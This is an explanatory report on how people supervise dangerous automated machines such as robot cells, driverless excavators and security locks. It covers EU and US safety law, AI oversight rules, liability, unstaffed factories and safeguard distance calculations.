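# Human supervision of dangerous automated machines: unstaffed factories, construction robots and security systems

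## What does it mean for a person to supervise a dangerous machine?

Human supervision of a dangerous machine means that a person remains responsible for an automated machine that could injure or kill someone. This supervisor may have to approve what the machine does, or may only watch it and stop it when something goes wrong. (EU law uses "supervisor" more narrowly, for the person in charge of a driverless mobile machine.) ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, which introduces the current safety standard for industrial robots, recounts how General Motors put the Unimate, a programmable arm exhibited in 1961, to work in a die-casting plant. Factories have had to supervise dangerous automated machines ever since, and such machines have spread to building sites and the doors of ordinary offices. What a supervisor can do about them varies considerably.

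A robot arm on a production line usually stands in a fenced space called a cell. The arm can hit a worker or crush them against something rigid. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, warns in its *Technical Manual* that robots can move fast and with great force through a space far larger than their base. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 reported accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robot-related work injured operators. During production, the supervisor stands outside the fence and can stop the cell and decide when it may restart. If somebody opens the gate, the cell should stop without the supervisor having to act.

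A driverless excavator often moves about near people, and it can strike them with its bucket or run them over with its tracks. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *HD현대사이트솔루션, 무인 자율 굴착기 첫 인도* reported that a model weighing about 22 tonnes went to a Swiss site in April 2026. In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics (2026), a San Francisco company that fits sensors and computers to existing excavators, announced that its machines were digging without an operator on customers' sites in the United States. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) reports that the cab is now empty on a number of sites. Bedrock says that a site manager sets the plan and the excavator carries it out, stopping whenever a person comes too close, but the company gives no figures for how reliably it stops. A supervisor at a distance can halt a machine like this only if the radio link works and the supervisor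 can see the danger in time.

A building's access-control system consists of card readers, electric locks and the software that links them. It hardly moves, but it can contribute to a death by keeping people in a burning building. The supervisor is often a guard who watches camera feeds at a desk and can release a door, keep it locked or send a colleague to look. "Stop" has no obvious meaning for such a system, because a stationary robot arm is mostly harmless, but a lock that loses power either opens or stays shut, depending on its design, and either outcome may be wrong.

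### What the supervisor has the power to do

*Humans in the Loop*, a law-review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), argues that the phrase "human in the loop" covers many different roles, and that regulators should choose among them instead of carelessly adding a person. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), these arrangements also fail in different ways, often for reasons outside the person's control, and the law can then make that person a scapegoat. It helps to ask whether the supervisor of a dangerous machine can authorise a start, approve each action, watch, stop the machine or restart it after a stop, because a supervisor can have some of these powers without the others.

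Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, a machine should normally start only when a person authorises it by deliberately operating a control made for that purpose. The operator must be able to make sure from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone. If that is not possible, the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning that leaves people time to get out or prevent the start.

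Approving each action is a much larger power. The site manager who sets the plan for a Bedrock excavator authorises a whole job, and nobody approves each swing of the bucket. Factories use closer approval when a worker has to stand beside a live robot, for instance to teach it a movement. The worker holds an enabling device, which is a three-position switch, and the arm moves only while the switch is held in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the arm, which is sensible because a frightened person might do either.

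Watching a machine is of little use without the power to stop it. Watching is also the part of supervision that people do worst over long periods, because they grow bored and tune out, as Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* warns. Engineers protect the power to stop the machine more carefully than any other. The European Union's regulation gives the stop control priority over the start controls, and requires that nothing prevent the machine from stopping once someone has ordered it to.

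Restarting a stopped machine causes accidents of its own. In one case that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. This restored the sensor's signal, and the robot resumed its programme and struck the worker, though nobody had decided to restart it. The EU regulation therefore requires a deliberate act to restart a machine after any stoppage, whatever the cause, but it lets a machine in automatic mode restart unaided if this creates no hazard. Bedrock's excavator apparently resumes in this way, since the company describes it as stopping "until the area is clear". Some robots that share a space with workers also do so. Safety then depends on the sensors detecting that the last person has left, which is arguably harder than detecting that the first has arrived, because somebody may be crouching behind the machine.

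These powers let us define two terms fairly exactly. A supervisor is *in the loop* when the machine waits for a person's approval before each dangerous action. A supervisor is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the supervisor does nothing, for example because of a phone call, the machine waits in the first case but carries on in the second.

Much of the vocabulary of supervision, including "in the loop" and "on the loop", comes from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* distinguishes robots that deliver force only on a human command from robots whose operator can override them. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still cites the first of these as a definition of "in the loop". For "on the loop", *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch and IHRC, 2013) describes the operator's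 power more exactly, as the power to intervene and terminate an engagement. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* draws much the same distinction for civilian systems, between a person whose input the system needs at particular decision points and a person who intervenes only by exception.

In 2012, Human Rights Watch counted an on-the-loop weapon as having no human in the loop if its supervision was very limited. The same reasoning applies to other machines, such as an excavator whose supervisor cannot see the site or can stop it only after a long network delay.

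One machine can also switch between the two arrangements during a shift. A robot arm may run in automatic mode with its supervisor on the loop, and an hour later a technician may be inside the fence holding the enabling device. Confusing the two would be dangerous, so the robot standard, as ANSI describes it, provides for a mode selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch, or another restriction, such as an access code.

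### Safe states, guards and stops

Most of the protection around a dangerous machine works without the supervisor. The *safe state* is the condition in which the machine can do the least harm, usually stopped and without power. A fenced robot cell should go into its safe state when a worker enters. Cutting the power does not always make a machine safe. A hydraulic arm that loses pressure can drop onto the person below, as OSHA points out, so the EU regulation requires that no moving part or load fall when the power supply fails. Some robots that work alongside people stop with the power still on so that they can resume faster, and a monitoring function must then keep them still.

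A *safety function* is a machine function that reduces a risk and whose failure would increase that risk. One example is the speed limit during teaching, which allows the robot to move at no more than 250 millimetres per second while a worker is beside it. If the limiter fails, the arm still follows its path, but the worker has less time to get away.

A *guard* is a physical barrier, such as the fence around the cell. People have to get inside for repairs, so the fence needs a gate, and the gate needs an *interlock*, a device that stops the machine when the gate opens and keeps it from starting until the gate is closed. Some machines keep moving for a while after they are switched off. If a person could reach the moving parts in that time, the European Union also requires a lock that holds the gate shut until the danger has passed. If any of these components is broken or missing, the machine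 must stop or be unable to start, so that a worn-out switch interrupts production instead of injuring someone.

An *emergency stop* is a control, typically a large red button, that a person uses to halt a machine when there is danger. After someone presses it, the stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the button. Releasing the button permits a restart but does not start the machine. The regulation allows the emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards, not as a substitute for them.

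Suppose a person needs one second to notice that something is wrong and press the button. At the teaching speed, the arm travels 25 centimetres in that second, and a quick worker may avoid injury. At ten times that speed, the arm travels two and a half metres and then needs more distance to brake. The supervisor would react too late to protect anyone standing within reach, and only the fence and its interlock could have prevented the injury.

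### Where the supervisor comes in the order of protection

Engineers put protective measures in a fixed order, and the EU regulation makes that order binding on manufacturers. Manufacturers must first design the hazard out, or make it as small as they can, and then guard against whatever hazard remains. They may rely on warnings, training and protective equipment only for what is left after those two steps. The robot standard covers the same steps under the headings of safe design, protective measures and information for use.

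OSHA describes a three-step version of the order of safety measures, in which the first duties fall on the manufacturer and the firm that installs the robot, and the last on the employer. Supervision belongs almost entirely to the last step, where it is listed among the employer's organisational measures, alongside safe working procedures and permits to work. OSHA ranks such measures as the least effective but allows that they are sometimes the right ones. The stop button is a partial exception because the manufacturer builds it in, but it protects no one until a person presses it, so it too depends on the supervisor.

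A death in 1984 illustrates the reasoning. According to OSHA's *Robotics*, a die-casting operator entered a robot's working range to do maintenance, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* adds that he had 15 years' experience in die-casting and that a one-week robotics course had taken place three weeks earlier. OSHA's manual analyses what appears to be the same accident and gives two possible causes: the pole stood where it created a crushing hazard, and the fencing let a worker walk in without triggering a stop. Moving the pole would have been a design change, and a proper fence with an interlock would have been a guard. Training seems to have been in place, but it depended on a man remembering the danger at the right moment. This is a single case, and training surely prevents accidents that nobody records,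 but it shows why design changes and guards come before training.

The supervisor is still needed because designers can guard only against hazards they foresee, and a person may notice others, such as smoke, a leaning trench wall or a child on the site. But by the engineers' standard, a design is unfinished if the machine is safe only while its supervisor is alert.

### Harm by accident and harm on purpose

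Factory robots and excavators harm people by accident. The work goes at least as well without the harm, and most of these machines have a safe state to fall back on. A security system that used force on an intruder, for instance with a stun weapon, would differ because its function would be to hurt or subdue the person. The distinction does not depend on severity, since a 22-tonne excavator can do far more damage than a stun weapon.

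Sensor errors have different consequences for ordinary machinery and for systems that use force. If an excavator's camera falsely detects a person, the machine stops and the contractor loses a few minutes. If a force-using system's camera misidentifies the night cleaner as an intruder, the system injures the cleaner. Makers of machinery can therefore tune their sensors to react too often and let the machine stop without human approval, since a mistaken stop usually does little harm. Makers of systems that use force have no similarly harmless error to favor. They also cannot follow the same order of protection, in which the hazard is designed out where possible and guarded where not. Designing out the hazard would remove the system's function, and a guard that kept everyone away from the weapon would defeat its purpose.

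The limits therefore have to differ for accidental and intended harm. For accidental harm, they can mostly apply to the machine, setting how fast it may move, where it may go and how reliably it must stop. Once a factory cell or an excavator meets them, there is little reason to make a person approve every movement. For intended harm, someone must first decide whether anyone may hurt this particular person at all, and how badly, which depends on who the person is and what he or she is doing. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons "apply force by definition", lack human judgement, and would struggle to tell violent protesters from peaceful ones, because no one can program or train them for every situation. The organisation campaigns against such weapons and had armies and police in mind, but a warehouse owner's machine would need the same judgement to use force. That is a reason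 to require a supervisor in the loop for force, while a supervisor on the loop may be enough for an excavator.

The existing rules for machinery do not cover intentional harm. The European Union's regulation excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, and the robot standard does not apply to military robots. A manufacturer could not show that an armed robot is acceptable by pointing to its interlocks.

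An electric lock holds people back on purpose, but it can also harm them by accident if it traps them in a fire. Engineers can guard against this by making sure the door opens from the inside. But an interlock can't decide whether to hold a suspected thief behind that door, because that is a decision about a person.

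## What does the law require of the supervisor and of the machine?

European law on supervising dangerous machines mostly binds manufacturers. The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive that had no special rules for driverless machines. Annex III of the regulation sets out the technical requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine. These requirements govern the supervisor's equipment, including the commands a machine may accept and the information it must send, but impose almost no duties on supervisors themselves.

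### Three permitted orders

The regulation defines a driverless machine as a mobile machine whose essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function, a remote link through which a supervisor receives alerts and gives orders. Section 3.2.4 of the annex allows the supervisor to order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. To steer or dig from a distance, a person must switch to remote control and then counts as a driver, under different rules.

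The link may accept these orders only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, so a contractor cannot switch off the link at night and leave the excavator digging.

Read literally, the condition about seeing the machine also applies to the order to stop. A supervisor whose camera had just failed would then be unable to stop the excavator, which legislators can hardly have intended. Manufacturers can avoid the problem by making the machine stop by itself when the picture fails. The regulation already requires that a lost connection cause no hazard, which for most excavators will mean stopping. An official guide could settle the point, but according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert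 Group on Machinery* (2026), an editorial group was still drafting one in April 2026, and the guide will not be binding.

Section 3.3, which matters more for safety, requires the control system of a driverless machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor has ordered the action. The machine must also work inside an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it. Section 1.2.1, a more general provision, requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors not lead to hazardous situations. Pressing "start" too early is a very foreseeable error, so the manufacturer has to design for it.

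### An excavator halts because someone has entered its area

If a surveyor walks up to a driverless excavator on an unfenced site, the excavator must detect him and stop without waiting for an order. If the supervisor needs to intervene, the link must raise an alert. If the supervisor then looks at the screen and dust is covering the camera, the link must block any order to start.

With a clear picture, the supervisor can leave the excavator stopped, start it or move it to a safe position. She might see the surveyor leave and press "start" without knowing that his assistant is crouching behind the tracks. The excavator's own detection must still prevent it from moving. Her order is a form of permission, which the machine may act on only if its safety functions allow.

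The same rule is a nuisance when the detector is wrong. If it mistakes a flapping tarpaulin for a person, the supervisor may recognise the error at once, but none of her three orders lets her overrule the detector. On the most natural reading, somebody has to walk over and remove the tarpaulin. The rule is harder to apply when a worker is pinned under the bucket. The supervisor might want to raise the bucket slightly, but it is unclear whether this counts as moving the machine to a safe position.

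The manufacturer could also let the excavator restart without the supervisor, since a machine in automatic mode is allowed to resume by itself where this is safe. Arguably, a halt that ends by itself needs no intervention and therefore no alert. People could then walk in and out of the excavator's path a dozen times in a shift without the supervisor being alerted, although a site manager would surely want to know.

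### Part-time watching and a complete view

Section 3.1.1 defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance". But section 3.2.4 requires information that gives the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It is hard to see how a supervisor who is not always watching could have a complete view.

The two provisions are consistent if the first describes the person and the second describes the equipment. On that reading, the link must provide a full view whenever the machine is working, but the supervisor need not watch constantly. Section 1.1.6(e) supports this reading because it directs manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". It protects "operators", a term that presumably includes a supervisor who starts and moves machines.

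On this reading, Annex III sets no time limit for responding to an alert and no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. It also relies heavily on the alerts, which have to cover "unforeseen or dangerous situations". A machine can raise an alert only about what its sensors and software register. If the excavator does not detect the crouching assistant, it sends no alert, and the complete view helps him only if the supervisor happens to be looking. Part-time watching therefore seems adequate for a machine in a well-fenced zone, but it adds much less on an open site, where the most likely failure is that the machine does not detect someone.

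The emergency stop is only a backup and does not fill this gap. Section 1.2.4.3 requires it to work in every operating mode, but none of the stop-control rules in section 1.2.4 apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery. Separate braking rules cover travel, and they largely assume a driver.

### Machines that change their own behaviour

Annex III has further rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", roughly those whose behaviour can change as they learn. Under section 1.2.1, such a machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. For example, an excavator may learn to fill its bucket more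 smoothly but not to save time by stopping closer to people.

The machine must also record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. A log of interventions and safety-software versions must cover five years. Both records may be used only to show a national authority that the machine conforms, when the authority makes a reasoned request. This provision gives injured workers no right to see them.

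It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes, as is done with many vision systems. If it does not, these limits would not cover a frozen detector, even one trained on millions of images, but the general rule that faults and errors in the control system must not create hazards would still apply.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of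 automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

The article is stricter about software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. This puts two people in the loop, whereas the Machinery Regulation requires only one person on the loop.

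The Act would originally have applied directly to AI safety components in machinery that requires an outside assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different list in the Act. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products on that list, and Article 14 is not one of them. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into Annex III through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Article 14 and nearby articles on matters such as risk management and data quality, as well as the Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

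The Commission will have to reconcile two views of the supervisor's role. Under Article 14, the supervisor can overrule the AI. Under section 3.3, the machine keeps performing its safety functions even if the supervisor orders otherwise. If an AI model detects people around the excavator, a literal copy of Article 14 might let the supervisor dismiss a correct detection of the crouching assistant as well as a false detection caused by the tarpaulin. The words "appropriate and proportionate" leave room for a compromise in which the supervisor may always overrule the model to stop the machine, but never to keep it moving. This would reduce production time somewhat but preserve the better part of both rules.

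The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is perhaps because the Machinery Regulation binds manufacturers and sellers, so a duty on users would fit awkwardly there. Employers still have general duties under workplace-safety law. But even if an excavator came with an excellent supervisory screen, no AI-specific EU rule would require the person using it to be trained or free to stop the job.

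### The dispute over the change

The main argument for the change is that manufacturers would otherwise have to assess the same equipment twice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, gives the examples of an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects humans. The manufacturer might have had to assess such a component under the AI Act and then assess the whole machine, including that component, under the Machinery Regulation. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had promised to push for exempting industrial AI where possible, and that the industry association DIGITALEUROPE applauded the result. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. Parliament approved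 the whole package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026).

According to Bracy, the consumer organisation BEUC objected that the package removes critical AI systems from the rules and that future delegated acts could weaken the remaining safeguards. The European Trade Union Confederation makes a fuller case in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, the driver has to brake, and afterwards no record shows why the system failed. The unions add that the Act already had mechanisms to prevent duplication. They are right, since according to a recital in the amending regulation itself, companies could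 fold the assessment of AI risks into their existing risk and quality procedures.

Some of the unions' other points are weaker. They describe a two-year limbo in which safeguards no longer apply to machinery, but the Act's duties for AI built into products had not yet begun to apply. The same amendment postponed those duties to 2 August 2028 for all such products, including lifts and toys, and machinery should have its own version by then. The gap comes from that postponement, which was a separate decision. The unions also write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It does not cover bias or the quality of training data, but its limits on self-evolving machines are aimed at much the same technology. A self-evolving forklift, for example, would have to keep a record of its safety decisions, although the driver could not demand to see it.

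Their remaining worry is the term "safety component", which helps decide which AI counts as high-risk. According to Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026), the new definition excludes AI that only helps users, optimises performance or automates. But that exclusion comes from a recital about components whose purpose is safety, and the definition itself still includes any component whose failure endangers people. AI-supported emergency braking qualifies because its purpose is to prevent collisions. The model that plans an excavator's digging has no safety purpose, but its failure can swing a bucket into someone, so it probably qualifies too, though a manufacturer could argue otherwise.

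The transfer looks defensible in principle, because a single set of requirements for each machine is easier to follow and enforce. Whether it leaves workers worse off depends mostly on a text that the Commission has not yet adopted.

### The United States relies on general duties

American law has no counterpart to section 3.2.4. OSHA states that it has no specific standards for the robotics industry. It instead applies general rules, such as those on machine guarding and on lockout, which means cutting off a machine's energy and locking it off before maintenance. Where no standard fits, OSHA can use the "general duty clause" of its founding statute, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

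According to the trade magazine Control Design, OSHA can issue a citation only if there is a hazard, employees are exposed to it, and a standard or the general duty clause has been violated. The magazine also reports that a required guard must not depend on the skill or attentiveness of employees. The two systems are alike on this point, because an American employer could not leave a robot unfenced and rely on an alert supervisor.

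OSHA places duties on employers. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, a law firm's summary, lists training, testing and maintenance among them, along with an acceptance test to confirm that the robot performs as expected on site. A European manufacturer has to show that a machine meets the legal requirements before selling it, while an OSHA inspector typically sees a machine that is already in use, sometimes only after it has hurt someone.

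Voluntary standards supply most of the detail that American law leaves out. OSHA (1987) told its staff that they could use an industry standard for robots, ANSI/RIA R15.06, and its technical manual still lists such standards beside its own. An employer does not break the law merely by departing from one, but OSHA can use a published standard to help show that a hazard was recognised and that a practical remedy existed. Standards give reasonably good guidance on fenced robots, on which industry has had decades to agree, but much less on new arrangements such as an excavator with an empty cab and a supervisor in another town.

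It is hard to tell which system prevents more injuries, because the data are poor even within Europe. A contractor studying accidents with high-risk machinery for the European Commission had to work with inconsistent national figures and limited detail. Participants at the April 2026 meeting stressed the need to establish whether the machine was at fault in each accident.

### The robot standard's short-lived status

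The American robot standard is a national version of ISO 10218 (Automation World, *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, 2025), so the United States and Europe now use much the same text. The standard is voluntary in Europe too, but following it can bring a legal advantage. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a machine that meets it has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers, so authorities have to show what is wrong with the machine.

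ISO published the current edition in February 2025, but the listing took another 19 months, partly because of an unresolved copyright question. The listing came on 7 September 2026 with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). The decision lists the standard under the old directive and repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027. The presumption will therefore last about four and a half months unless the Commission lists the standard again under the new regulation. In April 2026 the Commission was reviewing about 670 standards for listing under the new regulation, and it planned to add restrictions where a standard does not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. Without a listing, a robot maker can still follow ISO 10218 but would have to demonstrate conformity in some other way.

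IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the old edition required the same level of reliability for all safety-related control functions, whereas the new edition suggests a default for each. The default for the protective stop, which a gate or sensor triggers, is performance level d. On the usual scale, this means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The default for the emergency stop is level c, which allows up to three. Designers may choose other levels if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. The lower default for the emergency stop makes sense only if people rarely have to depend on it. The new edition also requires a separate "normal stop", partly so that workers no longer use the emergency stop to end a shift.

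### Who pays when the machine injures someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As before, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive now expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The company that writes an excavator's detection software can therefore be liable alongside the company that builds the excavator.

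Liability also lasts longer for software-driven machines. A manufacturer could traditionally defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence now fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after the sale affects it when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer that stops updating a detector it knows to be weak takes a considerable risk of liability.

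Claims also become easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. This may give an injured worker access to the records that the Machinery Regulation reserves for authorities. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If an excavator ran over someone while its supervisory function was inactive, the breach of section 3.2.4 could provide much of the proof.

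The directive keeps an older rule that a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party, such as a supervisor, contributed to the damage by an act or omission. If a defective excavator hits the surveyor and the supervisor was slow to press "stop", the manufacturer still owes the surveyor full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of the money from others.

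## How is a factory supervised when no one works on the floor?

An unstaffed factory runs normal production with nobody on the floor. It is also called a lights-out or dark factory, because robots can work without lighting. Staff still load materials, repair machines and watch screens somewhere else, and one of them occasionally has to walk in among the robots. Most of the danger comes during these visits, because the robots can't hit anyone while the floor is empty.

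### Two nearly empty factories

The best-known example is a factory run by FANUC, a Japanese company that uses robots to build more robots. Machine Design's *Barely There* quotes Jerry Perez, a manager at FANUC's American arm, who dates the effort to the 1980s. The article adds that "by one estimate" the factory builds 50 robots every 24 hours and can run untended for up to 30 days. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from the trade association AMT, repeats both figures as fact. Design World quotes a FANUC vice president who says the company also turns off the heating and air conditioning.

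The 30-day figure therefore comes from an estimate with no named author, and the other details come from FANUC's own managers. A run of that length would produce about 1,500 robots, so someone must have stocked many parts beforehand and made room for the output. The figure also covers only production, and a technician may well have been on call throughout.

Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, reports that Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing runs 11 production lines around the clock on an 81,000-square-metre site. Workers load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards, and they move finished phones to the packaging equipment. According to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*, people also handle supervision and maintenance. New Atlas (2024) describes a company video in which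 a few people in gowns and caps work in the plant's "war room".

Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, said in 2024 that 100% of the key processes at its phone factory were automated, whereas SlashGear gives the company's figure for the whole line as 81%. Both can be true, since Xiaomi decides which processes are key. The speed claims are harder to reconcile. Xiaomi gives the plant's capacity as 10 million phones a year, which SlashGear converts to one phone every 3.15 seconds. At the other claimed speed, one phone every six seconds, the plant would make only about 5 million a year, or almost 58 million if each of its 11 lines worked at that speed. The six seconds may refer to a single stage of assembly. SlashGear's correction relies on Xiaomi's own capacity figure, and nobody outside the company seems to have counted the phones or the people at the plant.

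Neither factory is evidence that a whole plant can run for long without staff. AMT considers automating single processes this way more realistic for most manufacturers. Siemens, which sells software for such plants, says unstaffed cells are more common than unstaffed factories.

### What the supervisor sees

Xiaomi's software reads tens of thousands of sensors that measure conditions such as soldering temperature, the pressure of robot arms and the vibration of conveyor belts. It issues maintenance alerts and corrects small deviations by itself, for example by adjusting the pump when the weather changes the thickness of the glue. Siemens describes much the same arrangement, in which people oversee production remotely and receive an alert when they have to step in. These supervisors are on the loop, and they usually go to the floor because of a fault that the software cannot correct.

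Most of this information concerns the product and the equipment. A jammed conveyor triggers an alert because output stops, but an injury to a person may not affect output. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes the country's first such death, at a car plant in 1979. A robot arm that fetched parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the body for another 30 minutes. On a busy floor, a colleague might have walked past sooner. An unstaffed factory needs another way to detect that someone has gone in and not come out, such as a log at the gate or a rule that nobody enters alone.

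### A technician goes in to clear a jam

In 1987 OSHA described the "corrective maintenance worker" as a new type of employee that robots had brought into industry, and said this worker was normally present during all operation. In an unstaffed factory, this worker may be at home. Suppose a metal casting sticks in a robot's gripper at three in the morning and an alert wakes the technician on call. She tries to free it remotely, fails, and drives to the plant. She then has to enter the cell, clear the jam and restart production, following a procedure in which each step prevents a different accident.

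To enter a robot cell with a locking gate, a worker presses a button to request entry, and the gate unlocks only after the robot stops. Opening the gate also triggers a protective stop. This prevents the arm from hitting someone who walks in during automatic production, which is how a die-casting operator died in 1984. An OSHA slide presentation lists a similar case, in which a robot completed its automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. OSHA cited the employer under the general duty clause.

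The interlock protects her only while the gate stays open and the circuit behind it works, and a colleague who finds the gate open at night might close it. She therefore locks out the cell by switching off the electricity and compressed air, putting her own padlock on each switch and keeping the keys. Next, she releases the pressure left in the cylinders and props up anything that could fall. Finally, she tries to start the robot to confirm that it has no power.

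Lockout keeps the machine from starting while she is inside, whether or not anyone meant to start it. Layne mentions an injection-moulding machine in Michigan that began its next cycle automatically while a worker was on top of the robot, looking for maintenance tools. In a case that Washington State's investigators published in 2018, a warehouse worker was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when it became active again and crushed the worker. A driverless forklift has no fence, and so no gate to open, which meant that without lockout the worker depended on the vehicle staying still.

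People skip lockout because it takes longer than the repair. If a cell jams ten times a night and each lockout takes ten minutes, the plant loses 100 minutes to jams that a person could clear in seconds. American rules exempt minor, routine servicing during production if another measure protects the worker effectively. That exemption is reasonable for a well-guarded hatch, but a tired technician can also use it as an excuse to reach in. Redesigning the gripper so that castings seldom stick is a better remedy.

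Sometimes a technician can free a part only by moving the arm, so the power has to stay on. She switches the cell to manual mode and uses a handheld control. The arm then moves only at the slow teaching speed, and only while she holds the enabling switch. IBF Solutions lists the speed limit as mandatory under the new robot standard, and the enabling switch as mandatory under certain conditions. By default, both must be as reliable as the protective stop. Together, they prevent a fast, unexpected movement at close range. But the switch mainly protects the person holding it, so if a colleague has a hand in the gripper where the technician can't see it, only the slow speed protects the colleague.

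The last step is the restart. The technician leaves the cell, takes off her padlocks and closes the gate. Closing it should not start anything. She must press a reset button outside, where she can see the whole cell, and then give a separate start command. This prevents the robot from starting with somebody still inside. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the British edition of a standard on where to put safeguards, also covers whether a person inside can reach these controls. The fence must be high enough, or the button far enough away, that nobody can reset the cell from inside.

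If two technicians enter the cell, each should fit a padlock so that the power stays off until both have come out. This is more dependable than asking whether everyone is clear. It also prevents a danger particular to unstaffed factories, where a supervisor 50 kilometres away could restart the cell from a screen without seeing a technician who may be in the camera's blind spot. The new robot standard also includes cybersecurity requirements, which are clearly relevant to any connection that can restart a robot.

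### How far away a light curtain has to stand

Nelson Shea (2025), who works for the robot maker Universal Robots and has led much of the international work on robot safety, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the standard requires a cell to protect people but leaves the method open. Instead of a fence, designers can use laser scanners or a light curtain, a row of parallel light beams that stops the machine when something interrupts them.

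A locked gate holds people back until the robot has stopped. A light curtain holds nobody back, so it must stand far enough away that the robot stops before a person can reach it. The standard for this distance is ISO 13855. In the notation of its older edition, from 2010, the basic formula is

S = K × T + C

where S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from the interruption of the beams until the machine stands still. C is an extra distance for the part of the body that gets through before the curtain reacts.

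For a curtain that can detect an object 30 millimetres thick, C is 128 millimetres. If K is 1,600 millimetres per second, roughly a brisk walk, and T is 0.3 seconds, the distance is 1,600 × 0.3 + 128 = 608 millimetres, about the length of an arm.

If a supervisor had to press a button to replace the automatic stop, and needed one second to notice the person and react, T would rise to 1.3 seconds and S to 2,208 millimetres. One second is optimistic, because it assumes that she was already looking at the right screen. If she needed ten seconds to answer an alert, S would be more than 16.6 metres, and a factory that had to keep that distance could fit very few robots in its building.

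The 608 millimetres illustrates the principle and is not a design value. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, warns in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* that the edition in force since November 2024 makes the calculation more complex. Pilz says the standard also covers the ways people can get around a safeguard and the measurement of overrun, which is the distance the machine travels after the signal to stop. Overrun can increase as brakes wear. Every additional tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 millimetres to the required distance, so a curtain that was far enough away when the cell was new may be too close five years later.

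According to BSI, the standard does not account for people who run, jump or fall. Someone running at four metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.3 seconds the robot takes to stop, about twice the distance in the example. A light curtain also detects only what is crossing it, so the beams are clear again once the technician has stepped through. The cell must then stay stopped until somebody resets it or a scanner confirms that the floor inside is empty.

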